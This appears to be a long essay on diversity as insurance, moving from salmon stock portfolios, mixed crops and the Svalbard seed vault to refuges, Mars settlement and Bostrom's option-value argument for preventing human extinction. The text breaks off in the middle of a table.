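The best-known measurement comes from sockeye salmon in Bristol Bay, Alaska. Salmon return to breed where they hatched, so each population adapts to its own waters. Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* reports detectable genetic differences between fish in streams less than a mile apart. In *Biocomplexity and fisheries sustainability*, Hilborn, Quinn and colleagues (2003) counted several hundred spawning populations and credited this variety with keeping the fishery productive through major changes in climate.

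Daniel Schindler and colleagues quantified the effect in their 2010 paper, *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*. They used five decades of data, which according to Scientific American included the counts, ages and timing of the fish. They compared the variability of the bay's total returns with that of its separate stocks, and estimated that a single uniform population would have been 2.2 times as variable. According to SeafoodSource's *Population diversity vital to salmon fisheries*, such a fishery would have had to close about ten times as often, once every two or three years instead of once every 25.

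The estimate for closures is less directly based on data than the estimate for variability, because nobody has observed a Bristol Bay with only one population. Closures could plausibly increase by much more than 2.2 times, since they happen only in very bad years. On a bell curve, a shortfall that occurs in 4 percent of years would occur in about 21 percent if the spread were 2.2 times as wide, a fivefold increase. The estimated tenfold increase must therefore also depend on the shape of the distribution and the rule for closing the fishery.

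California's Chinook salmon are an example of declining diversity. In 2008 managers closed the fishery for the first time in its 157-year history. Carlson and Satterthwaite, in *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex*, studied nine Central Valley rivers from 1957 to 2008. They measured variability as the standard deviation of annual returns divided by their mean. Adding up varying returns always smooths the total somewhat, so they also calculated how much smoothing to expect if the rivers were equally large and their returns were unrelated.

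| Basin | Rivers | Average variability of one river | Variability of the total | Reduction | Reduction with equal, unrelated rivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | 5 | 0.714 | 0.440 | 38% | 55% |
| San Joaquin | 4 | 1.163 | 0.850 | 27% | 50% |

For equal rivers, the formula above gives these reductions if k is about 0.23 in the Sacramento basin and 0.38 in the San Joaquin. Adding the San Joaquin rivers to the Sacramento total reduced its variability by only another 2 percent. The two basins were not closely correlated, but the Sacramento usually received about ten times as many fish, so the San Joaquin was too small to make up for a bad year in the Sacramento. Carlson and Satterthwaite therefore thought restoring the San Joaquin populations would do most to strengthen the portfolio.

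Correlations between the rivers were also stronger in the last 25 years of the data than in the first 25. Hatcheries had long moved fish between rivers, and the populations are now genetically indistinguishable. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, found the same trend in the Snake River basin, where more than 90 percent of Chinook populations became more synchronized over 40 years while hatchery production grew. Bristol Bay showed no such change. A planner who measures k once and assumes it is constant may overestimate the protection, because management that maintains fish numbers can also raise k.

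### Mixed fields

Comparing rivers in Alaska and California can't isolate the effect of diversity, because the rivers differ in many ways besides the variety of their fish. Researchers can isolate it in field experiments, where they decide what grows where. David Tilman and colleagues sowed prairie plots in Minnesota with one to sixteen species and followed them for a decade. In 2006 they reported that total plant growth varied less from year to year in the more diverse plots, even though the growth of individual species in those plots varied more.

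Some experiments have estimated the benefits of crop diversity in money. In Yunnan, China, Youyong Zhu and colleagues persuaded farmers across whole townships to plant rows of valuable but disease-prone glutinous rice among rows of resistant hybrid rice. In results published in 2000, rice blast, a fungal disease, was 94 percent less severe on the glutinous rice than where farmers grew it alone, and its yield was 89 percent higher. The gross value of the harvest per hectare was 14 percent higher than for hybrid rice alone and 40 percent higher than for glutinous rice alone. These gains come from less disease and better use of the land, so they don't measure what a farmer would pay for a steadier income.

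More recent work on grassland better separates the insurance value of diversity from its effect on average profits. In *Grassland biodiversity can pay* (2018), Seth Binder and colleagues used experimental data to work out which mixture a landholder should sow, given seed prices, hay sales, payments for storing carbon and aversion to risk. They found that even a landholder indifferent to risk would choose a highly diverse mixture, though less diverse than a natural prairie. Diversity has no insurance value for that landholder, so higher average profits must justify it. Bruce Hungate and colleagues (2017) valued the carbon stored in two grassland experiments and found that the first added species supplied half the value gained by going from one species to ten.

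Many of the services people want from nature do not need much variety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity Preservation* gives the examples of farmland and salt marshes that filter water, both fairly simple systems. It reports some agreement among ecologists that moderately diverse systems are highly productive and that further diversity may protect them against shocks. This supports keeping several kinds of plant in a field or region, but it gives little reason to protect a rare species that contributes almost nothing to total output.

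### What an insurance policy can replace

A farmer can also manage risk by buying crop insurance. Baumgärtner and Quaas (2008), in *Managing increasing environmental risks through agro-biodiversity and agri-environmental policies*, model a risk-averse farmer who chooses both an insurance policy and a mix of crops, each of which can partly replace the other. If an insurer covered every loss at a price equal to the average payout, the farmer would have no reason to accept a lower average yield for a more varied mix. But varied farmland also makes public benefits such as carbon storage more reliable, which the farmer has no reason to consider. Cheap crop insurance could therefore reduce diversity below what is best for everyone else.

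Financial insurance works by sharing losses among people who do not all lose at once. An insurer with customers in only one valley faces the same k as the farmers, and a drought across the valley can bankrupt it. A larger insurer can spread the risk over several countries, but if harvests fail in all of them, its payments will not replace the missing grain. Fiegenbaum adds that insurance distributes a loss without reducing it, that money may not restore an ecosystem after irreversible damage, and that financial insurance cannot cover disturbances that are still unknown. Financial insurance is therefore a good substitute for variety when losses are local, familiar and repairable, but a poor one for the disasters that most concern long-run planners.

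These disasters are also the hardest to measure. *Insurance Value of Biodiversity in the Anthropocene is the Resilience Value?* argues that economists have put insurance value into practice only in specific cases, and that empirical studies rarely look at the slow changes that determine whether an ecosystem can recover. A farm might show twenty years of steady yields while its soil thins. Because the yields varied so little, the calculated risk premium would stay low until the crop failed.

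### The vault at Svalbard

Storing seeds is the other substitute for growing diverse crops. Gene banks keep seeds from thousands of crop varieties so that breeders can use them later. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 on an Arctic island, holds spare copies of their collections. According to the Norwegian government, a typical sample is about 500 seeds in an airtight aluminium bag. The depositing gene bank seals up to 400 samples in each crate. The crates are kept at minus 18 °C in chambers cut into a mountain, where the frozen ground reduces the energy needed for cooling.

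The Svalbard vault stores seeds for free, but they still belong to the gene bank that sent them, and the vault cannot distribute them to anyone else (News Ghana, *Arctic Seed Vault Hits 1.3 Million Samples in Historic 2026 Deposit*, 2026). By October 2026, it held more than 1.4 million samples from over 130 gene banks (Xinhua, *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022*, 2026). Masud (2026) estimates in *Inside Svalbard* that these make up around 40 to 50 percent of the world's unique agricultural seed collections.

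The vault is cheap for what it holds. Construction cost 48.5 million Norwegian kroner (newsinenglish.no, 2017), or about $9 million at the time. NordGen, the Nordic gene bank, spent about €350,000 managing the deposits in 2025 (*Annual Progress Report 2025*), or about €0.25 per sample. That figure excludes the upkeep of the building and the much larger job of growing, drying and packing the seeds, which many poorer gene banks can do only with outside money.

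It also leaves out repairs. According to the Crop Trust's *Press statement on the seed vault* (2017), water got into the entrance tunnel because the permafrost had not formed around it as the designers expected. Norway then spent 200 million kroner, about four times what the vault had cost to build, on a watertight tunnel, a new cooling system and better security. Planners had chosen the site partly because the cold would protect the seeds without human help. A warming climate threatens both crops in the field and the frozen ground around the vault, so the two risks are less independent than they seemed.

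The vault has been used once to restore a collection on a large scale. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept its main collection near Aleppo, Syria. The civil war cut its staff off from the gene bank, but they had already sent copies of much of the collection to Svalbard. ICARDA withdrew 38,073 samples in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and 24,057 in 2019, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and rebuilt a working collection. It has since resumed sending seeds to the vault, including 2,707 samples in June 2025 and 1,164 in February 2026. Apart from ICARDA's withdrawals, NordGen records only ten samples that gene banks took back to grow fresh seed.

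An insurer would treat this as a claims record. By the end of 2025, the gene banks that deposit seeds had a combined total of more than a thousand years of cover, and one had made a major claim. This suggests a claim rate of somewhat less than one in a thousand per gene bank per year. Because this estimate rests on one event, the true rate could easily be several times higher or many times lower. Wars also tend to threaten several gene banks in the same period. Sudanese staff rescued seeds from their country's civil war in 2024, and the vault took in 1,884 of their samples the next year. Ukraine sent 773 samples in October 2026, its first deposit since the Russian invasion of 2022. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault* reports that the country has now transferred about a tenth of its national collection.

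The monetary value of ICARDA's recovery of its seed samples from Svalbard is the difference between having those copies and relying on the next best option, which would have been to ask other gene banks for any duplicates and collect the rest again from farms and hillsides. The number of samples recovered does not measure that difference. Some of the old varieties would no longer have been growing at those sites, and their value to breeders depends on how often a stored variety solves a problem.

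Frozen seeds do not last indefinitely. NordGen warns that depositors must eventually replace ageing samples, and it has begun a hundred-year experiment on 14 crops, with germination tests every ten years and the first due in 2030. Some crops, such as cocoa, have seeds that die when dried and frozen. A vault insures against the permanent loss of a variety, but a mixed field or a river system with diverse salmon also insures against a bad year. Plants in a field can also adapt to new pests and weather, while stored seeds do not.

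### When searching a seed collection pays

Critics of gene banks sometimes note that breeders rarely request most of the samples. Douglas Gollin, Melinda Smale and Bent Skovmand examined this in *Searching an Ex Situ Collection of Wheat Genetic Resources* (2000). Their model resembles the one for medicines, except that a breeder must decide in advance how many samples to test, because each round of testing takes time. The breeder should add samples until the expected improvement from one more is worth less than the cost of testing it.

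In a simplified version, suppose that resistance to a new pest would be worth $10 million, after allowing for the years of breeding before farmers can plant it. Each test costs $100, and one sample in 1,000 is resistant. As with medicines, another sample helps only if the n others all fail. Its expected benefit is

$10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ,

which stays above $100 up to about 4,600 samples. If one sample in ten were resistant, the breeder should stop at about 90. If only one in 200,000 were, even the first test would return $50 on average and the search would not be worth starting. Time matters as well. A further ten years of breeding, at a discount rate of 5 percent, would reduce the best number from 4,600 to about 4,100.

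Gollin and colleagues applied their fuller model to searches for wheat that could resist a fungal leaf disease and the Russian wheat aphid, an insect that reached the United States in the 1980s. The best size of search depended heavily on how much damage the problem did, how long breeding would take and how resistance was distributed among the samples. They concluded that a sample may go unused for years without this showing that it has little value. For most problems, breeders can use familiar varieties, which are easier to work with. They turn to obscure ones when a serious problem has no solution elsewhere, so those samples are unlikely to be used often.

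These inputs are better known than those for undiscovered medicines. Laboratories know what a test costs, economists can estimate the damage from a pest that is already spreading, and past searches show how common resistance has been. But nobody knows how many samples will resist a pest that has not yet appeared. Past pests are some guide to the next few decades, but much less to the next few centuries.

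### A repository on the Moon

In *Safeguarding Earth's biodiversity by creating a lunar biorepository* (2024), Mary Hagedorn of the Smithsonian's National Zoo and Conservation Biology Institute and her colleagues propose a backup on the Moon that would survive disasters on Earth. It would begin with frozen skin cells from animals. These must be kept far colder than seeds, at around minus 196 °C, and on Earth this takes regular supplies of liquid nitrogen. Some craters near the Moon's south pole never get sunlight and are colder than that, so a store there would need neither power nor staff to keep it cold. Engineers would still have to protect the cells from radiation. The team has been developing its methods on the starry goby, a small reef fish.

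The leaking tunnel at Svalbard was one of the team's reasons for considering a store on the Moon. It would be safe from a warming climate, a war in the Arctic, a long power failure or a government that stopped paying for maintenance. It would also survive an asteroid impact or a nuclear war that destroyed repositories on several continents.

The chance that a cell repository on the Moon would save a species is the chance that the copies on Earth are lost, multiplied by the chance that, if they are, somebody can still travel to the Moon and turn the cells into living animals. A catastrophe severe enough to destroy every well-kept repository on Earth would probably also end spaceflight for a long time. Refuges for people might preserve some of the necessary skills, but a small group of survivors would need food crops long before it needed reef fish. Reviving an animal from a skin cell also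 usually takes eggs and a surrogate mother from a closely related species, which would have to have survived on Earth.

A lunar repository therefore makes most sense as protection against neglect, when one on Earth loses power or funding while the rest of the world carries on. More copies on Earth, held in different countries under different governments, would cover much of the same risk and be far easier to inspect, replenish and retrieve.

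## Refuges and settlements as insurance against human extinction

Seeds and frozen cells are useful only if people survive to grow them. Several writers have proposed insuring humanity in the same way, by keeping some people where a global catastrophe is unlikely to reach them. *Islands as refuges for surviving* lists proposals for underground bunkers, converted nuclear submarines, bunkers in space, and colonies on the Moon and Mars. These are all meant to reduce the chance of a common-cause failure, in which a single event kills everyone. Adding more people in the same place would not reduce that chance.

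### What a refuge has to do

Beckstead argued in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) that a refuge makes a long-run difference only if a global catastrophe occurs, the people in the refuge survive it, and they can help civilization recover when nobody outside could manage without them. If enough people elsewhere can rebuild, the refuge doesn't change the long-run outcome, however well it protected its inhabitants.

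The number of future lives that a refuge saves on average is therefore

q × s × b × V,

where q is the probability of a catastrophe that leaves nobody outside able to rebuild, s is the probability that the people inside survive it, b is the probability that they then rebuild, and V is the number of people who will live if they do. This assumes that humanity's survival is good on balance.

Suppose a refuge for 100 people costs $10 billion to build and run for a century, q is 1 in 100,000, s is one half and b is one fifth. Suppose also that V is 10¹⁴ lives, the conservative figure in Newberry (2021), *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, for a humanity that never leaves Earth. The refuge then saves 100 million future lives on average, at $100 each. If we count only the 100 inhabitants, the cost is $20 trillion per life. Beckstead makes the same contrast without numbers,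 saying that the cost per life saved is unimpressive but the cost per future generation could be very low. The cost per future life rises to $1,000 if one of the four factors is ten times smaller, and to $1 million if all four are.

### Catastrophes of the right size

Scientists can estimate the risk of natural disasters from the record of past ones. The chance that an asteroid at least 10 km across hits Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Astronomers have now tracked nearly all of the large ones, and Newberry puts the risk for the next century at 1 in 150 million. Eruptions large enough to threaten the world's food supply happen every 680 to 2,100 years, which is a 5 to 14 percent chance per century. Most estimates of the risk of nuclear war are around 1 percent a year, but they range from 0.1 to 10 percent, which over a century means anything from a one-in-ten chance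 to near certainty. There is no comparable record for engineered pandemics.

These are the chances of the event, and q is much smaller because most such events would leave many survivors. Our ancestors survived many huge eruptions, including Toba about 74,000 years ago. An American government study in 1979 estimated that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35 to 77 percent of Americans and 20 to 40 percent of Russians within thirty days, which is far from extinction. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, wrote that for every global risk except possibly advanced AI, extinction is much less likely than a lesser catastrophe. It also judged recovery significantly more likely than not, but called the probability highly uncertain. That uncertainty is unavoidable, since no global industrial civilization has ever collapsed.

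Beckstead considered which of the catastrophes proposed by other writers a refuge could help with. Some, such as runaway AI or self-replicating nanotechnology, would kill the people in the refuge too. Others, such as earthquakes, would leave plenty of people to rebuild. Beckstead found only two in which refuge inhabitants might plausibly be the sole survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and cobalt bombs, which would spread long-lived radioactive fallout. No country is known to have built a cobalt bomb. If one did, the cobalt's radioactivity would halve every 5.26 years, so people in a bunker with a year's food would have to come out while 88 percent of it remained.

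That leaves global food shortages and social collapse. A refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's surviving people, food and skills. It might still help if it were isolated enough to keep its food, or if its people were organized while other survivors were scattered. But a remote survivalist community or an armed group holding a grain store might do just as well.

### Shelters that already exist

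Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, say that a good refuge should be isolated, secret and self-sufficient. People should live in it all the time, because a catastrophe may come without warning, and there should be enough of them to repopulate the world. They recommend making the refuge completely independent of Earth's surface, which means building it underground, underwater or in space. An underground refuge would have to get rid of waste heat and grow or synthesize food without sunlight.

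Existing shelters meet some of these requirements. According to Beckstead, Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population but only four and a half months of food. American nuclear submarines carry more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days, though the crews were all male until the 2010s. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology and away from most infectious disease. Together, these peoples are probably humanity's best refuge. Their existence lowers the value of any new refuge, which would matter only if they also died out or never rebuilt an industrial society.

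### Ranking the islands

A bunker can hold only a small fraction of the people who keep an industrial economy running. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson therefore looked for whole countries that might serve as refuges. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020), they compared 20 island states on nine aspects of their location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest well behind. In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), they combined 14 published indices into a score from 0 to 1, and again Australia came first (0.71), followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58).

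Boyd and Wilson then considered catastrophes that block sunlight. They reduced each island nation's food production by the amount that a climate and crop model predicts after a nuclear war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Five of the 38 nations would still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly enough to avoid weight loss. The table shows those five and the three that would not reach that level after this war but would after a much smaller one.

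| Island nation | Kilocalories per person per day now | After the war | People it could feed beyond its own population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 1,948 | short by 145,000 |
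| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | short by 44 million |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | short by 61 million |

These figures come from a preprint, and the published version revised some of them without changing the conclusions. They also describe a case close to the worst. Another estimate is that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 30 million tonnes of soot, with a 90 percent range of 14 to 66 million.

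Boyd and Wilson next ranked the eight nations on 13 indicators, including energy, manufacturing, political stability and military spending. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland again came first, second and third. But their case study of New Zealand was much less encouraging. The country imports all its diesel and has closed its only oil refinery. Trucks carry almost all its food, and only 1.2 percent of its vehicles are electric. Its exported milk powder alone could supply about 90 percent of the calories its people would need after the war, but only if somebody could still collect and process the milk. Boyd and Wilson concluded that without trade, New Zealand could revert to an eighteenth-century farming economy.

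A country's rank depends on which catastrophe the ranking is for. None of the 13 indicators measured whether a country could refine oil. One of them, the share of people who use the internet, counted in a country's favour, but *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) treats reliance on digital technology as a weakness if a cyberattack or solar storm brings down power grids.

Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, asteroid impacts, eruptions, pandemics and the loss of electrical infrastructure, and found no place that is resilient to all of them. Australia came up most often as a resilient country, but this is not fully independent support for the earlier rankings, because Boyd co-wrote the review and it draws on those rankings. The review is more useful for showing how the requirements for resilience conflict. An industrial country could make food in factories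 if there were too little sunlight for crops, but farmers who use little fertilizer would keep their harvests even if industry stopped. A set of dissimilar countries would therefore make better refuges than several countries like Australia.

### How well isolation worked against Covid-19

The COVID-19 pandemic provided some evidence about s. Jehn and colleagues report 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though islands generally scored worse on health security. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal, while other places had 166.5 more. Places that chose exclusion or elimination also tended to have other advantages, so the policy does not account for the whole difference.

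Few island nations could keep out pandemic flu just by cutting travel, and most would also need measures such as screening and quarantine, according to *Small islands and pandemic influenza*. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* found that closing the border in a very severe pandemic can be worth the cost if it has some chance of working. A refuge does not have to be an island. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* studied China and Western Australia, which both kept infections low for about two years. While the paper was under review, China began struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia decided to open its borders. Both also kept trading with the outside world throughout, which a refuge could not do after a global collapse.

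### Rebuilding, and archives to help with it

A hundred people may be enough to repopulate the Earth. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, pointed out that fewer than 100 founders populated the Americas and Polynesia, though a group that small would take thousands of years to fill the planet again. But the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that 100 people could not support industry and perhaps not even farming, so they might have to start as hunter-gatherers. He suggested including hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in a refuge, along with the tools they use. Even a larger group might not rebuild industry. The historian Joel Mokyr argues that industrial society depended on a particular scientific and industrial culture, which might never have developed anywhere if it had not developed in Europe. Beckstead infers that, if Mokyr is right, even survivors who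 knew that culture might never rebuild an advanced civilization. The industrial revolution happened only once, so we cannot settle this from history.

An archive of knowledge might speed up recovery. Baum and colleagues include libraries, seeds and tools among the things a refuge should hold. Text is much cheaper to protect than people, because copying it costs almost nothing and only one copy has to survive. Hanson was sceptical, expecting machines to break down quickly and most books to have little practical use in a very small society. Any disaster that left survivors would probably also leave many ordinary libraries standing. The most useful archive would therefore contain what those libraries lack, which is printed instructions that a village could read without a computer and follow with the materials it has.

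Written instructions also leave out much of what skilled people know. New Zealand flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery, even though its engineers can look up almost any manual. Researchers could cheaply test part of an archive's value by giving untrained volunteers instructions and seeing whether they can smelt iron or grow enough food. The results would be better evidence about b than anything available now, although they would not show whether a society could combine hundreds of such skills.

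### The price of a future life

Matheny estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts that could cause extinction, and Newberry updated the calculation for the asteroid searches carried out since the 1990s, which cost about $600 million. Newberry multiplied the 1 in 1.5 million chance of a large impact by an assumed 1 percent chance that it would end humanity, an assumed 1 in 20 chance that early detection would prevent the damage, and 10¹⁴ future lives. Dividing the cost of the searches by this expected number of lives saved gives $18,000 per life. The table shows how this figure changes when one input changes.

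| Change | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| None | $18,000 |
| Detection prevents the damage half the time | $1,800 |
| A large impact has a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity | $180,000 |
| Humanity spreads through the solar system (10²⁷ lives) | less than a millionth of a cent |

The first two changes are each tenfold and alter the answer by the same factor. The third multiplies the future by ten trillion, and no plausible correction to the other inputs could offset that.

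Newberry also put the cost of finishing the search at just under $1,800 per life. That calculation treats the 1 in 150 million chance as the chance of extinction itself and assumes the search would remove nearly all of it. With the 1 percent and 1 in 20 used earlier, the cost would be $3.6 million per life.

Asteroid detection, however, can be justified without considering the distant future. Counting only the deaths from smaller impacts, Newberry estimated a cost of $31,600 per life, far below the roughly $9 million at which governments commonly value a life. The case for the refuge in the earlier example, at $20 trillion per inhabitant, depends entirely on V and the discount rate. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, points out that at 5 percent a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives in five hundred years. At that rate, if 100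 million people are born every year, all future births count as only 2 billion, and the refuge's cost rises from $100 to $5 million per life. Beckstead conjectured that ordinary work on biosecurity, nuclear security, or producing food quickly in a crisis would do more for humanity's long-run survival than refuges. Such work would also help people alive now.

### Mars as a backup

Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, is the best-known advocate of a backup on another planet. He has long argued that a settlement on Mars would let some people survive an apocalypse on Earth. In February 2026 he put the Moon first, saying SpaceX could build a city there in under ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty (CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead* (2026)). By July SpaceX planned to have self-sustaining cities on Mars between 2045 and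 2055, according to RTTNews' *SpaceX Targets Moon And Mars Colonies With AI Robots* (2026), although it had not yet shown that it could reliably refuel in orbit. Musk's dates have often slipped. BGR's *Elon Musk Has Shifted SpaceX's Focus From Its Mars Base* (2026) lists earlier targets of 2018 for the first rockets to Mars and 2024 for the first crew, and reports that about half of the launches of Starship, the rocket for these missions, had ended in explosions.

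The engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2020 that 110 settlers could survive on Mars, by comparing the work needed to stay alive with the hours they would have. Musk has spoken of a million. The larger number is more relevant to insurance, because the settlement would have to make everything itself. Survivors on Earth could go back to farming if they lost their industry, but people on Mars would need machines to breathe. A settlement that imported even one essential component, such as computer chips, would outlive Earth's factories only until its spares ran out, so it would offer almost no protection against a permanent collapse on Earth.

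Matheny suggested that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space. After the worst nuclear winter in Boyd and Wilson's table, Australia would still have air, water and four times the food its people need, making it more hospitable than Mars. Baum and colleagues reply that space refuges could become much cheaper by "piggybacking" on missions that governments or companies fly for other reasons. This is a fair point if somebody is going to build a Mars city anyway, but making that city independent would still require extra spending.

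Philosophers have also argued about whether protection from extinction could justify settling Mars. Ian Stoner thinks people should leave the planet alone, because settlers would damage it as an object of scientific study. Joseph Gottlieb replied in 2019 that reducing the risk of extinction could outweigh that damage. His argument assumes that settlement would reduce the risk, which the political scientist Daniel Deudney disputes. Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that expansion into space would make extinction more likely, partly because the technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. Independent societies on two planets might also fight each other, and there is no record from which to estimate how likely that is.

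### Which threats distance protects against

The table assumes that the refuge and the settlement can both support themselves.

| Threat | Refuge on Earth | Settlement on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact, huge eruption or nuclear winter | Helps if it can feed itself in the cold and dark | Helps, but many people on Earth would probably survive anyway |
| Engineered pandemic | Helps if it closes before anyone infected arrives | Helps, because the journey acts as a quarantine |
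| Collapse of power grids and networks | Helps if it can work without them | Helps if its machines do not depend on Earth's networks |
| Nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst | Little help | Little help, because the radiation would reach both planets |
| Hostile advanced AI | Little help | Little help |

Mars has its clearest advantage in a pandemic. The journey takes at least six months, so most infections would become apparent before the ship arrived. A trip to the Moon takes two days, which is shorter than the incubation period of many diseases. The short trip makes the Moon easier to settle but a worse refuge from a pandemic. A long journey gives less protection against someone who wants to kill everyone and deliberately sends a pathogen, for instance in cargo.

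Distance protects a settlement least against hostile AI. Beckstead thought that such a powerful enemy would have little trouble destroying any survivors, and a radio signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes. Under SpaceX's plans, robots would build the settlements before people arrived, and 100,000 satellites would link the settlements to Earth and supply computing power for the robots. A fault or an attack that spread through the software running these systems could disable systems on both planets. Against such threats, equipment that people can run by hand may matter more than distance. Jehn and colleagues note that Ukraine kept its power grid going after Russian cyberattacks by switching to manual control.

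The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the century from 2020 at 1 in 6. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from all natural causes together at 1 in 10,000. These are one person's judgements, but they give a rough upper limit on how much a settlement could reduce the risk. A Mars settlement that protected humanity perfectly against everything except AI would reduce the total from about 17 percent to about 10 percent, and only if it became independent before any of the other catastrophes happened.

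## Keeping humanity alive so that later generations can decide

The refuge calculation assumed that humanity's survival is good on balance, but nobody knows whether it is. Future people might live wonderful lives, or they might cause misery for themselves, animals or conscious machines across many planets. Philosophers disagree about how much happiness it would take to outweigh such misery. One response is the option-value argument that humanity should survive anyway, because later generations will know more than we do and can decide what to do.

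### Bostrom's argument

The best-known version of the argument, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), starts from moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which account of what is good or right is correct. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effect on anyone. We may not know whether biodiversity has final value, meaning value for its own sake. But if we are sure that the loss would not be good, and unsure whether it would be bad, we have a reason to prevent it. Human survival is a harder case because it could turn out to be good or bad, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to favor or oppose it.

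Bostrom also imagines a fully reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked best at the time and was in fact dismal. It would be safer to learn more before wishing. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. We are profoundly unsure what we should ultimately aim for.
2. If so, there is great value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it.
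3. Preventing an existential catastrophe preserves that ability.
4. Preventing an existential catastrophe therefore has great option value.

The later chooser's competence matters at step 3. Bostrom writes that our descendants would need much better knowledge and judgement, a much greater ability to solve global problems together, more powerful technology, and values that have not become corrupted. Survival guarantees none of these, and Bostrom does not claim that it does. He warns that a civilization might destroy itself if it gained some technologies before it had enough insight and coordination.

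How much step 3 assumes depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom includes extinction, but also a future in which humanity develops advanced technology and permanently wastes most of its potential. This makes step 3 nearly true by definition, because a world that has permanently lost the ability to steer towards anything good has already suffered the catastrophe. But preventing every such outcome takes far more than keeping people alive. Refuges and asteroid searches mainly reduce the risk of extinction, and if only extinction counts, step 3 is a claim about what the survivors' descendants will be like. Rozendal (2019) points out in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis, that we can't simply assume they will be wise and altruistic.

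In the same paper, Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He bases it on the number of future lives at stake. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, the future holds about 10¹⁶ lives, a hundred times the figure used for the refuge. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom says maxipok is not an absolute principle, since there are other moral aims. The rule also treats every outcome that avoids catastrophe as OK, although the value of an option depends on how well somebody uses it.

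### What our descendants would have to get right

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, tried to quantify a narrow version of this option, the freedom of later generations not to settle other planets. They chose it because a civilization spread across space would contain vastly more beings than one on Earth, so most of the good or bad in the future probably depends on whether settlement happens and how it goes. Humanity has this choice only if it survives, because extinction would rule out settlement permanently.

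Leaving the decision to later generations helps only if they would decide better than we would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider whether later generations might have better values, a better understanding of what space settlement would be like, and a greater willingness and ability to act on moral reasons. They expect progress in at least some of these. But to refuse settlement when it would be bad, our descendants would have to pass a threshold in all of them, so a little progress would not be enough. Even with good values, they might have to give up large profits and coordinate well enough to stop every group from settling space on its own.

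Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that when they modelled these considerations, with a 90 percent confidence interval of −0.9 to 0.9 for the value of the future, the option was worth 0.07. The units are arbitrary, so the 0.07 means something only in comparison with the interval. Their article gives the result without the formula, but a simple illustration provides a scale. Suppose the value of the future follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with that same interval, and a universe without humanity is worth zero. The standard deviation is then about 0.55. A perfect later chooser keeps every good future and replaces every bad one with zero, which is worth

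0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22,

where 0.40 is a constant that comes from the shape of the curve. The estimate of 0.07 is about a third of this.

The difference could arise because later generations may not choose well. If our descendants had an independent 68 percent chance of passing each of three thresholds, they would pass all three 31 percent of the time, and the option would be worth about 0.07. With a 30 percent chance for each, it would be worth 0.006. Nobody has measured these chances, and they are unlikely to be independent. A society that reasons well about ethics may also be better at cooperating, which would make passing all three more likely.

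The answer also depends on centring the curve on zero. If the average future were worth 0.3, with the same spread, a perfect later chooser would add only 0.10 because fewer bad futures would need stopping. If the average were −0.3, a perfect later chooser would raise it to 0.10, but one who stopped only a third of bad futures would raise it only to −0.17. The later chooser's competence therefore matters most to people who are pessimistic about the future. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may have little or no idea whether the average is positive.

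Brauner and Grosse-Holz also distinguish doubt about what is right from doubt about who will be in charge. In their example, they assign invented values to settling space in four equally likely cases.

| Correct moral view | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating good lives matters too | −5 | 100 |

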